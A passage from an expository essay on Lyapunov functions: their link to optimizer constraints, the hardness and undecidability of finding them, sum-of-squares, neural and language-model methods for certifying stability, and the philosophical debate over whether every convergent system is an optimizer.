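Experiments matched the analysis. On the loss (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂², the range excludes the minimum once λ is above 2/3, and the final loss began to rise when λ was roughly 0.6. In an image classifier trained with λ = 10, all the weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) applies the same method to Muon, a newer optimizer. With weight decay, Muon limits the factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, again to at most 1/λ. For neural networks, both optimizers solve their constrained problems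 only in a limited sense, since the proofs show convergence to points that meet the standard first-order conditions for a minimum, which need not be the best points.

H is one of infinitely many Lyapunov functions, and three things explain why it revealed an objective. First, Chen and colleagues had the program and knew which quantity in it was the gradient of the loss. Second, they looked for a single formula that would work for every loss. For one fixed loss, we could get a different ranking by multiplying H − H₀, where H₀ is the minimum of H, by a function that is constant along trajectories, but the result would generally have no simple connection to f. Third, they knew that training is meant to produce the weights and that the momentum is only a means to that, so it made sense to minimize H over m.

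This last piece of knowledge matters even without weight decay, a case in which Chen and colleagues found two Lyapunov functions for the family of algorithms that includes Lion. For Lion, both amount to the loss plus a multiple of the momentum's size, but the multiples differ. The functions therefore rank combinations of weights and momentum differently, though minimizing either over the momentum leaves the same loss.

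Finding H also took mathematical experience. Chen and colleagues started from known inequalities about convex functions and worked "backwards with some guesswork". *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) notes that such searches have generally relied on hand-designed templates or prior insight into the proof.

An observer without H could discover the constraint by changing the loss. Suppose the loss is −x for a single weight x, so increasing the weight always lowers the loss. Lion stops at x = 1/λ, where decay balances the sign term. Ordinary gradient descent with a penalty of λx²/2 added to the loss also stops at 1/λ, so the resting point does not show whether the weight is constrained or penalized. If the loss is changed to −100x, Lion still stops at 1/λ, but penalized gradient descent stops at 100/λ.

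## How hard is it to find a Lyapunov function?

Converse theorems guarantee that every attractor of an ordinary differential equation has a Lyapunov function V, but not that V has a simple formula, such as a polynomial, or that a computer can find the formula in a reasonable time. For linear systems, V can be quadratic, and a computer can find it quickly by solving the Lyapunov equation. Adding a single product term to a linear system can rule out a polynomial V.

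### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function*, give such an example, the system

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

Here y decays to 0 whatever x does. While y is above 1, x moves away from 0, and once y is below 1, x shrinks. To see that every trajectory converges to the origin, take

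V = ln(1 + x²) + y²

and write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

V' = −2s + 2sy − 2y² = −2(y − s/2)² − 2s(1 − s/4).

The last term is negative unless x = 0, and then V' = −2y². So V falls everywhere except at the origin. It also grows without limit as the distance from the origin increases, so the basin is the whole plane.

Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), rules out polynomials by comparing the values of V at two points. The solution from (x₀, y₀) is

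x(t) = x₀e^(−t)e^(y₀(1 − e^(−t))), y(t) = y₀e^(−t),

so a trajectory that starts at (k, k) is at (e^(k−1), 1) after ln k units of time. From (20, 20), for example, x reaches about 178 million by the time y has dropped to 1. A polynomial V would have to be lower at the second point than at the first. But V(k, k) grows no faster than some power of k, whereas V(e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially, so this fails for large k. (If V(x, 1) happens not to depend on x, the same argument works from (k, αk) for some other α > 0.) The logarithm avoids the problem, since ln(1 + x²) + y² drops from about 406 to 39 on the way from (20, 20). Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, show that no ratio of polynomials works for this system either.

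The difficulty arises only far from the origin. The function x² + y² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative wherever y < 1, except at the origin. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, cite Matthew Peet's theorem that exponentially stable polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. Peet and Papachristodoulou later proved a version for Lyapunov functions that are sums of squares of polynomials, with a bound on their degree. A computer can search for such functions efficiently.

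### No polynomial even near the equilibrium

Peet's theorem requires exponential convergence. Bacciotti and Rosier found a stable polynomial system with no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Their example needs an irrational coefficient, which a computer could not store exactly. Ahmadi and El Khadir gave an example with rational coefficients, a degree-seven system in the plane, in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018).

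A simpler example is now known. It is homogeneous, which means that every term on the right-hand side has the same degree, in this case three. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, write it with integer coefficients in x and y, but its polar form is easier to read:

r' = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin, and its distance from the origin grows about 34-fold during part of each half-turn. It then shrinks by even more, so that every half-turn leaves the distance at about 4 per cent of its earlier value. The function

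V = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ)

compensates for the temporary growth, and V' = −2r²V.

A polynomial would have to vary with the angle in a similar way. Raising its degree allows more variation with angle, but it also makes V more sensitive to the growing distance, so the two effects compete. For a homogeneous polynomial V, let g be the derivative of ln V with respect to θ, divided by the degree. V can fall only if the gap

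w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g

is never negative. Now compare the second Fourier coefficients, which measure the parts that oscillate twice per turn. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the coefficient of g is always smaller than 1 in size, whatever the degree. The coefficient of w is at most 1, because w is nonnegative and has average 1. Together they have to cancel the coefficient of 5 cos 2θ, which is 5/2, and they are too small. A Lyapunov function given by a convergent power series is impossible too, since its lowest-order terms would form such a polynomial.

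This example refutes a conjecture of Ahmadi's that every asymptotically stable homogeneous polynomial system has a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function. A weaker statement is true. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that all these systems have a rational one, meaning a ratio of polynomials. For the example, Liu and Fitzsimmons give

(x² + y²)((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵.

Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, its degree may be very high. In *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields*, Ahmadi (2011) constructs, for every d, a stable cubic system in the plane that has a polynomial Lyapunov function but none of degree d or lower. He also gives a system with a homogeneous Lyapunov function of degree 4 but none of degree 6, so failing to find one at a given degree does not rule out lower degrees.

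### A logic problem inside a vector field

In the same paper, Ahmadi proves that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for homogeneous cubic systems. The proof starts from a logic problem called one-in-three 3SAT. Given a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that exactly one entry in every clause is true.

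Let a, b and c be variables that equal 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause (a, b, c) requires a + b + c = 1, which holds when only a is true. The clause (not a, not b, not c) requires (1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c) = 1, or a + b + c = 2. Each clause can be satisfied on its own, but no assignment satisfies both.

Ahmadi encodes such a problem as a polynomial that is zero exactly at the solutions. For the first clause alone it is

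p = a²(1 − a)² + b²(1 − b)² + c²(1 − c)² + (a + b + c − 1)².

The first three terms vanish only if every variable is 0 or 1, and the last only if the clause holds. A fourth variable y then brings every term to degree four:

V = a²(y − a)² + b²(y − b)² + c²(y − c)² + y²(a + b + c − y)².

The vector field is the negative gradient of V, so with x = (a, b, c, y) the system is x' = −∇V.

V is never negative, and it is 0 at (1, 0, 0, 1), which encodes the solution. This point is therefore a minimum, so the gradient there is zero and the system does not move from it. The same is true of every multiple of the point, including multiples arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is not asymptotically stable.

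The second clause adds the term y²(a + b + c − 2y)², which makes V zero only at the origin. Since x · ∇V = 4V for any homogeneous polynomial of degree four, the gradient is nonzero wherever V is. So V' = −|∇V|² is negative away from the origin, and every trajectory converges to the origin. In general, the system is asymptotically stable exactly when the logic problem has no solution.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. A polynomial-time test for asymptotic stability would give one for one-in-three 3SAT, and hence for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, so P would equal NP. The problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that it remains NP-hard even if all the coefficients are small numbers.

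Ahmadi's result therefore rules out a polynomial-time test only if P ≠ NP, which remains open. It does not need the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, but an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial, so the refutation does not change what NP-hardness implies.

Along trajectories of the hard systems, |x|² changes at the rate −2x · ∇V = −8V, so if such a system is stable, the squared distance from the origin is a Lyapunov function. This function is easy to guess, but checking whether the guess is right is hard, and here it amounts to determining whether the system converges at all.

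### Systems that imitate computers

In a 1976 list of problems, Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide if an equilibrium is stable when the equations are polynomials of fixed degree with rational coefficients. He conjectured that the problem is undecidable once the degree and dimension are high enough, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case.

In 1993 da Costa and Doria proved this for a larger class of equations, whose right-hand sides may also contain functions such as sines and exponentials. These can express things that polynomials cannot express directly. For instance, sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number.

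Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999) proved that no algorithm decides global asymptotic stability for all saturated linear systems. Such a system multiplies its state by a matrix at each step and then cuts off every coordinate at −1 and 1. The cut-off is the only nonlinearity, and without it, solving a Lyapunov equation would decide stability.

Proofs of this kind build a system that imitates a computer. A register machine, for example, stores a few whole numbers and the label of its current instruction. Each instruction adds 1 to a number, or subtracts 1 unless the number is already 0, and then specifies the next instruction. Such machines can run any program, and Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will halt. If we can turn each program into a system that is stable exactly when the program halts, no algorithm can always decide stability.

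Stability concerns all nearby starting states, so the system must do more than imitate the program from one of them. Most of these states encode no sensible computation. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, handles them with a machine that runs the program under a time limit. When the limit runs out, the machine erases its memory, reloads the correct input, raises the limit by at least one step and starts again. If the program halts after T steps, the machine halts after at most about T restarts from any starting state, but if the program never halts, the machine restarts forever.

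Korda then builds a homogeneous polynomial system that imitates this machine and whose distance from the origin grows at each restart by at most a fixed factor. If the program halts, the same bound on total growth holds for all trajectories, so the origin is stable. If it does not halt, one trajectory's distance from the origin grows without limit. Scaling down a trajectory of a homogeneous system gives another, slower trajectory, so this growth can start arbitrarily close to the origin, and the origin is unstable.

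This confirmed Arnold's conjecture for stability without convergence. A month later, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) confirmed it for asymptotic stability. Its theorem covers homogeneous systems of every odd degree three or higher, in every sufficiently high dimension. AI systems found both proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified the main theorems.

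For homogeneous systems, asymptotic stability is undecidable in a one-sided way. Every asymptotically stable homogeneous system has a rational Lyapunov function, and a procedure due to Tarski can decide, for each degree, whether a Lyapunov function of that degree and a suitable form exists. A program that tries one degree after another will therefore eventually confirm stability if the system is stable. If it is not, the program runs forever, and someone watching it can't tell at any point whether it would succeed at a higher degree.

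### Typical systems may be easier

Even if a problem is hard in the worst case, an algorithm may still succeed on almost every system of practical interest. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that hardness results imply that difficult cases exist when there are many variables, but often don't produce one of reasonable size. Shevchenko and colleagues do not compute how many dimensions their result needs, and say only that their bound is very large. Korda's result for plain stability needs only five dimensions. Korda leaves dimensions three and four open and gives an algorithm for homogeneous systems in the plane.

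The local question is usually easy. If the linear part of the equations at the equilibrium makes trajectories converge, solving the Lyapunov equation confirms this in polynomial time and gives a quadratic V that works near the equilibrium. If the linear part has an eigenvalue with positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. Only eigenvalues with zero real part can leave the answer open, and a matrix chosen at random almost never has one. In the hard cubic systems, the linear part is zero, so every eigenvalue is zero. Eigenvalues with zero real part also occur outside proofs, for example at a Hopf bifurcation or in mechanics without friction.

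The basin can be hard to determine even when local stability is trivial to prove. In x' = −x + F(x), where every term of F has the same high degree, |x|² always decreases near the origin. But according to Shevchenko and colleagues, Korda has also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether the basin of such a system is the whole space.

### Objectives that no procedure reliably finds

If we call V a system's implicit objective, the undecidability theorem implies that no procedure can reliably extract such objectives in a predictable time. For any one stable system, some program prints a suitable V, because V can be written into the program, but a useful procedure would have to find V from the equations and work for stable systems in general.

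Suppose that a procedure finds a rational Lyapunov function for every stable homogeneous cubic system in some high dimension, within a time limit that we can compute from the equations. We could then run it on any homogeneous cubic system in that dimension up to the time limit, check its answer with Tarski's method, and declare the system unstable if the answer is missing or wrong. This would decide asymptotic stability for these systems, which no algorithm can do. So for every procedure and every computable time limit, there are stable systems that have a rational Lyapunov function but for which the procedure does not find one in time.

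Approximate values of V at single states are easier to get. We can simulate the trajectory from a state and add up Massera's integral for a suitable α without knowing a formula for V, but we need to know when to stop. For the same homogeneous cubic systems, no computable function of the equations can bound the time every stable system takes to get from distance 1 to distance 1/2 from the origin, because such a bound would also let us decide stability.

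## Can a Lyapunov function be learned by computer?

No procedure can find a Lyapunov function for every stable system within a predictable time, but computers now find them for many systems with up to about ten variables. Each method searches a restricted set of functions, such as polynomials, neural networks or short formulas, and then tries to prove that the function it finds satisfies Lyapunov's conditions. The proof doesn't depend on how the function was found, so the search can use guesswork.

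### Sums of squares

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so one way to prove that V never increases is to write −V' as a sum of squares of polynomials. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general, but a computer can look for a sum of squares efficiently. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = zᵀQz, where z is the vector of all monomials up to half the degree of p and Q is some symmetric matrix that is positive semidefinite (uᵀQu ≥ 0 for every vector u). Setting p = −V' and matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of Q and the coefficients of V. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers exist. The same program can require V minus a small multiple of the squared distance from the origin to be a sum of squares, which keeps V positive away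 from the origin.

Take the system

x' = −x³ + y, y' = −x − y³

and try V = ax² + 2bxy + cy². Then

−V' = 2ax⁴ + 2bx³y + 2bxy³ + 2cy⁴ + 2bx² + 2(c − a)xy − 2by².

Near the origin the last three terms dominate. The x² term requires b ≥ 0 and the y² term requires b ≤ 0, so b = 0. The xy term then takes both signs unless a = c. This leaves 2a(x⁴ + y⁴), which is a sum of squares. So V = x² + y² works, with V' = −2x⁴ − 2y⁴, and any other quadratic the search could return is a multiple of it.

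The size of Q limits the method. If −V' has degree six, Q has 10 rows for two variables, 286 for ten and 176,851 for a hundred. The search also covers only polynomials, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Rounding errors can invalidate a proof even when the solver reports success. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked seven certificates from a sum-of-squares tool against the exact conditions, and four failed.

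### Neural certificates

Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions. Training one to be a Lyapunov function usually follows a loop:

1. Sample states from a region and train the network V so that V > 0 and V' < 0 at those states.
2. Search the region for a state where one of the conditions fails.
3. Add any such counterexample to the samples and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, check the conditions formally at every state in the region.

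*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), an early example, trained a controller and V together. It used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, to look for counterexamples. If the solver proves that there are none, V is a certificate. Li, Zhong and colleagues later pointed out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) that the method mishandled the controller's output at the target. The target could therefore fail to be an equilibrium, so the guarantee of convergence was unsound.

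Many newer verifiers compute bounds instead. For x' = −x + x³ and V = x², the rate of change is V' = −2x² + 2x⁴. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.8, the first term is at most −0.5 and the second at most about 0.82, so V' is at most about 0.32. This bound is too loose to show that V' is negative, because the two terms reach their maxima at different points. Splitting the interval at 0.65 gives upper bounds of about −0.14 and −0.03, so V' is negative on both halves. In higher dimensions, the verifier bounds V' on boxes and splits only the boxes where the upper bound isn't negative.

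Splitting does not help at the equilibrium. On the interval from 0 to h, the same calculation gives V' an upper bound of 2h⁴, which is positive however small h is. Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small set where V ≤ c₁. They prove that if V falls wherever it is between c₁ and a higher level c₂, and no trajectory leaves through the edge of the region, then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the small set and stays there. By Conley's argument about trapping regions, the small set contains an attractor, but this could be a tiny cycle instead of the intended equilibrium.

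### How large a system can be

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, made verification part of training. Their method trains the network to lower the computed bound on each box, rather than correcting single counterexamples, and this makes the final check easier. Their largest system is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to estimate its own state. Including the estimation errors, the state has eight dimensions. The final check went through about 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours, whereas an earlier method had needed 8.9 hours for a region 164 times smaller. The certified region still fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box of states they considered. If the drone knows its state exactly, the state has six dimensions, and the check took 49 seconds for a region that fills about 1 per cent of its box.

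Li and colleagues get larger regions from Zubov's equation, whose solution reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the basin. They train V to approximate this solution, so its values show roughly where the basin ends, and they sample states on both sides of that edge. To avoid the slow process of simulating every trajectory until it converges, they write the total future cost as the cost of the next short stretch plus the cost from the state it leads to, which the network already estimates.

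For a cart that balances a pole, a four-dimensional system, they formally verified a region more than 330 times larger than the best earlier one, in about 21 hours. For the six-dimensional planar drone, the region was about 150,000 times larger than the best earlier one. A search found no counterexamples in it, but the 58-hour formal check proved only that trajectories cannot leave a smaller set inside it. For a drone in three-dimensional space, which has 12 dimensions, they simulated over a million trajectories and all converged, but a longer search could often still find states where V did not fall.

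Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, verified a ten-dimensional region for a drone with a different certificate, a metric in which neighbouring trajectories approach each other. Training took less than ten minutes. The check evaluates a matrix at 2ⁿ corners for n dimensions, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Sindhwani, Tu and Khansari (2018), in *Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning*, note that finding a metric M of this kind amounts to finding a Lyapunov function of the form fᵀMf.

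### Formulas proposed by AI

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to translate a system's equations into a formula for V. A person can read this formula, unlike a V that is itself a trained network. Training needs solved examples, and no general method finds V for a given system, so they chose a random V first and then built a system that lowers it. The system combines motion down the slope of V with motion along its level sets, like the circling part of the spiral sink. Simplifying the equations then hid V.

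This produced a million polynomial systems and a million non-polynomial ones, with two to five equations each. A model trained on the polynomial systems solved 99 per cent of new systems generated the same way. It solved 73 per cent of randomly generated systems that a sum-of-squares solver had already solved. Adding just 300 examples of an easier problem, in which V may be 0 away from the equilibrium, to the training data raised this to 83 per cent.

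The hardest test used random systems with no known solution. The best models solved 11.8 per cent of polynomial systems with two or three equations, 10.1 per cent of those with up to five, and 12.7 per cent of non-polynomial systems. A Python version of SOSTOOLS, the standard sum-of-squares program, solved about 1 per cent of the polynomial systems. An unknown share of the test systems is unstable and has no Lyapunov function, so the models' success rate on solvable systems must be higher. The models also found a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo's system, which has no polynomial one. Alfarano and colleagues gave 25 master's students half an hour to solve three easier problems each. The students solved 9 per cent, and the model solved 84 per cent of problems of the same kind.

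The transformer's advantage over sums of squares disappeared in a later test. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) ran the original SOSTOOLS on 400 polynomial systems from the same families. It solved 174, while the Python version solved 92 and the transformer 81. Their test required a function only on a bounded region and allowed five minutes per system, so it is not equivalent to the earlier one. But the result suggests that the Python version was a poor substitute for SOSTOOLS.

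SLyM solved 218 of the 400. It uses a small language model to propose the terms of V, such as x², xy or xeˣ, and computes the coefficients with a convex program. Computing the coefficients separately accounts for much of the gain. When Fu and colleagues kept the terms of the transformer's formulas and recomputed only the coefficients, the transformer's score on 600 systems, including 200 non-polynomial ones, rose from 141 to 263. SLyM scored 326. On 109 systems from the control literature, SLyM solved 92 and SOSTOOLS solved 68. Fu and colleagues' acceptance test used numerical checks as well as proofs, so the scores include some unproved results.

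In Cao and colleagues' method, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a function, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean must verify each condition exactly. If a check fails, the model receives the counterexample or the unfinished proof and tries again, up to a total of five candidates. The method certified 81 of 105 systems, 63 of them without feedback. Some of the tasks concern safety (proving that trajectories never enter a forbidden set) instead of stability. Of the 51 systems that at least one of five older tools could handle, the method certified 40. The older tools together certified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions.

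### Learning without a model

All these methods need the system's equations. With only measurements, someone has to argue that V falls at states nobody has measured.

One kind of guarantee is statistical. If V falls along n independent random test trajectories, with 95 per cent confidence it fails to fall along at most about 3/n of trajectories drawn in the same way. Nicholas Boffi and co-authors proved related bounds in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020), for functions trained on trajectories. By the same reasoning, the million simulations of the 12-dimensional drone imply that at most about three in a million starting states fail to converge. Those states could still span a wide region, because in 12 dimensions a cube with three millionths of the volume of a larger cube is 35 per cent as wide. The guarantee also doesn't cover starting states chosen in another way, for instance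 by someone looking for a failure.

Another approach is to fit a model to the data and certify it. *Data-driven discovery of polynomial ODEs with provably bounded solutions* (2026) adapts the sum-of-squares search by fitting a polynomial to the unknown rate ∇V · f. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the physics of a planar drone with a small neural network. A proof about either model applies to the real system only if the model is close enough to that system.

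Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, work out how small. They compare the model with the true system on a grid of states. If the largest error on the grid is e, the error anywhere between grid points is at most

e + ½(L₁ + L₂)d,

where d is the diagonal of a grid cell, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the true system and the model can change with the state. The condition on V then needs a margin of at least this error times the steepest slope of V. L₁ has to come from knowledge of the physics, since no finite set of measurements can rule out a sudden change between grid points. A grid with ten values per axis also needs ten billion measurements in ten dimensions. And the condition cannot hold at an undisturbed equilibrium, where V is already 0 and has no room to fall by a fixed margin.

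Giesl and colleagues estimate f from noisy measurements of the velocity and then compute a V with a chosen rate of decrease. They bound the error in V' and prove that it shrinks towards zero as the measurements become denser, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. The bound leaves out a ball around the equilibrium, because V' is so close to zero there that a small error can change its sign. Its constants also depend on the unknown system, so nobody can tell from the measurements alone whether they have enough data. The theorem requires f to have more continuous derivatives in higher dimensions, with 8 in three dimensions and 17 in nine.

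Stronger assumptions allow much larger systems. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei, 2025) studies networks of small parts whose connections are known. Each part obeys polynomial equations of limited degree, so one sufficiently varied trajectory per part supplies enough equations to eliminate the unknown coefficients. Zaker and colleagues design a controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function for each part, then combine these functions into one for the whole network, provided that the parts disturb each other weakly enough compared with their own damping. This works for networks with up to 2,000 state variables, and the work required grows only in proportion to the number of parts. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that without such a division, the number of samples typically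 grows exponentially with the dimension.

For a learned robot controller, it may be enough to know which starting states lead to success. Ewerton Vieira and colleagues find these states by computing Conley's decomposition on a grid of boxes. The resulting Morse graph shows which recurrent groups of boxes can lead to which others, and numbering the groups in the graph's order gives a rough complete Lyapunov function. Their method MORALS (2023) first trains a network to compress the state into a few dimensions and builds the graph there. They applied it to a humanoid robot whose state has 67 dimensions and a three-fingered robot hand with 96. Compressing the state means they lose a formal guarantee, because the network may send two states with different outcomes to the same point.

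These systems are still tiny compared with a large AI model. SLyM's language model, which is small by current standards, has about two billion weights, so its training is a system with at least 250 million times as many dimensions as the eight-dimensional one that Shi and colleagues verified. If a box were split once along each of two billion axes, the number of resulting boxes would have about 600 million digits.

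### Which function the search returns

Most of these searches stop when they find one Lyapunov function that passes the checks, and which one they find depends on the allowed functions and the training loss. In the sum-of-squares example, the only valid quadratics are multiples of x² + y². If the search allows degree four, x² + y² + ½x⁴ and x² + y² + ½y⁴ are also valid, and they rank the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) in opposite orders. Li and colleagues' loss favours one function by fixing the running cost in advance as a power of the distance from the target.

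The form of a model can determine whether the learned system follows a gradient. Sindhwani and colleagues learned a motion from seven recordings of a person drawing the letter S. One type of model they used can only represent motions of the form −∇V, so the motion it learned descends a function V whether or not the person's hand motion did.

Fu and colleagues also list a textbook system,

x' = −6x + 2y, y' = 2x − 6y − 2y³,

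which happens to be ordinary gradient descent on

U = 3x² − 2xy + 3y² + ½y⁴.

The published Lyapunov function is the squared speed of the motion, and SLyM found x⁴ + y⁴. Either one proves convergence. But U is lower at (1.1, 1.1) than at (1, −1), about 5.6 compared with 8.5, while x⁴ + y⁴ is higher, about 2.9 compared with 2. If a designer had built this system to minimize U, SLyM would give them a correct certificate that ranks these two states in the wrong order.

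## Is every convergent system an optimizer?

Every attractor of an ordinary differential equation provably has a function that keeps decreasing along solutions as they approach the attractor. Whether every system with an attractor is therefore optimizing something depends on what "optimize" means, and philosophers and biologists have argued about nearly the same question since the 1940s.

### From convergence to optimization

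The argument has five steps.

1. An optimizing system tends to move from any state in a large set, its basin, to a small set of target states, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. This is Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization*.
2. The target set of such a system is an attractor.
3. Every attractor has a Lyapunov function on its basin.
4. So every optimizing system lowers some function throughout its basin.
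5. Lowering a function until it reaches its minimum is optimizing it, so every system with an attractor is an optimizer.

Flint himself draws the parallel with attractors. A review posted under *The ground of optimization* goes further and calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system moved to another state in the basin will still converge.

That is nearly right, but the definition doesn't explicitly require stability, so the one-way circle fits the wording of step 1 even though its end point has no Lyapunov function. The clause about perturbations would exclude this system if it covered constant pushes as well as single displacements, because any constant forward push, however small, keeps the state circling.

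Flint also requires an optimizing system to be physically closed, so that it includes whatever does the optimizing. Frictionless mechanics preserves volume in the set of possible states, so if that set has a finite volume, a system that is literally closed has no attractor smaller than the whole set. A ball in a sealed valley comes to rest only if the description leaves out the atoms it warms. Flint notes that closed systems eventually run down, and suggests either allowing an outside power source or judging the system only up to some time T. The converse theorems fit the first suggestion better, since they concern all future time.

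Step 3 holds for differential equations with a continuous right-hand side. It can fail for discontinuous rules, and under noise it requires more than convergence. Where step 3 holds, step 4 follows but adds no information. A compact invariant set is an attractor exactly when it has a Lyapunov function, so saying that a system lowers a function is another way of saying that it has an attractor. The function can even be built by integrating along the system's own future trajectory, and it is one of infinitely many. Step 5 is the only step that adds a new claim, and people dispute it.

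### Degrees of optimization

Flint's leading example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from an estimate of 1. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the next steps correct the error and the answer is still √2. This recovery is unusual, since most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

It does have limits. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but with his step size of 0.001 the rule is

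x⁺ = x − 0.004x(x² − 2).

Every positive estimate below about 15.9, such as 10, leads back to √2. An estimate of −1 leads to −√2, and an estimate of 0 stays at 0. An estimate of 100 becomes about −3,900 at the next step and keeps growing in size.

Flint does not think that a ball rolling into a valley has much in common with a mind. He places both on a scale and grades systems in three ways:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which we can disturb the system, and how strongly, without stopping it from reaching the target. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position and speed. If we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also recover from a wall built across the slope.
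- Duality is the extent to which one part does the optimizing and another part undergoes it. A robot moving a vase splits up this way, but a growing tree does not.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory can do this. No change that small makes the ball roll somewhere else.

On this view the ball is a weak optimizing system. Flint thinks we should ask whether a whole system optimizes, and not expect to identify one part as the optimizer. A person could not earn money without a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing the person's income.

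Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on how we describe it. Flint excludes billiard balls rolling on a table, because moving one of them changes where they all stop. But he allows the target to be a set of states, and he accepts that a pruned tree will grow into a different shape from an unpruned one. If the target is "all balls at rest", the billiard table qualifies too, because after every disturbance the balls lose kinetic energy until they stop.

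The size of the basin has a similar problem. A program that sets an n-bit variable to 0 maps all 2ⁿ possible states to one. By adding bits, we can make the basin as large as we like relative to the target, but the task gets no harder.

### The ball in the bowl

Philosophers of biology had much of this debate earlier. In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel described two marks of goal-directed systems. Their behaviour is plastic, meaning they can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent, meaning they compensate for disturbances. His example was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it.

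A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. Nagel did not want to count it, because then nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would not distinguish between them. He therefore added a third requirement, orthogonality, meaning that the variables controlling the behaviour must be independent. The marble fails this requirement because, by the laws of physics, its distance from the bottom determines the restoring force.

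In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries six ways of making this third requirement precise and rejects them all. Requiring at least two independent variables would admit a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, because its length changes with the local temperature, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent restoring forces would admit a steel pendulum above a magnet. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.

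Nagel later required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the system's own structure and not just from laws of nature. A steam engine's governor passes this test, since the correction disappears when an engineer disconnects the governor. But the marble passes too, since its correction disappears when someone smashes the bowl. Finally, Bedau rejects the idea that it is enough to require a complex and indirect causal connection. He imagines a pendulum whose length depends, through a long chain of machinery, on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum meets this requirement but has no goal.

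Bedau answers that goal-directed behaviour must be good for something that has interests. If an animal kept its balance using an organ that contained a marble in a bowl, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system, although it would roll exactly as it does in any other bowl. If Bedau is right, no function of the marble's state can determine whether it is pursuing a goal, and step 5 fails. We would then need an account of which things have interests. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for one in the way organisms maintain themselves. They keep the link with dynamics by treating goals as transient attractors, but base the standard of success on self-maintenance.

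Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, adds that definitions based on behaviour cannot handle failure. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. It never arrives, so arriving cannot be what gives it the goal. Defining goals by attractors can also count a failure as a success. If a thermostat jams and the room settles at 40 degrees, the converse theorem gives a function that is lowest at 40. If we took that minimum as the goal, we would have to conclude that the jammed thermostat is working correctly.

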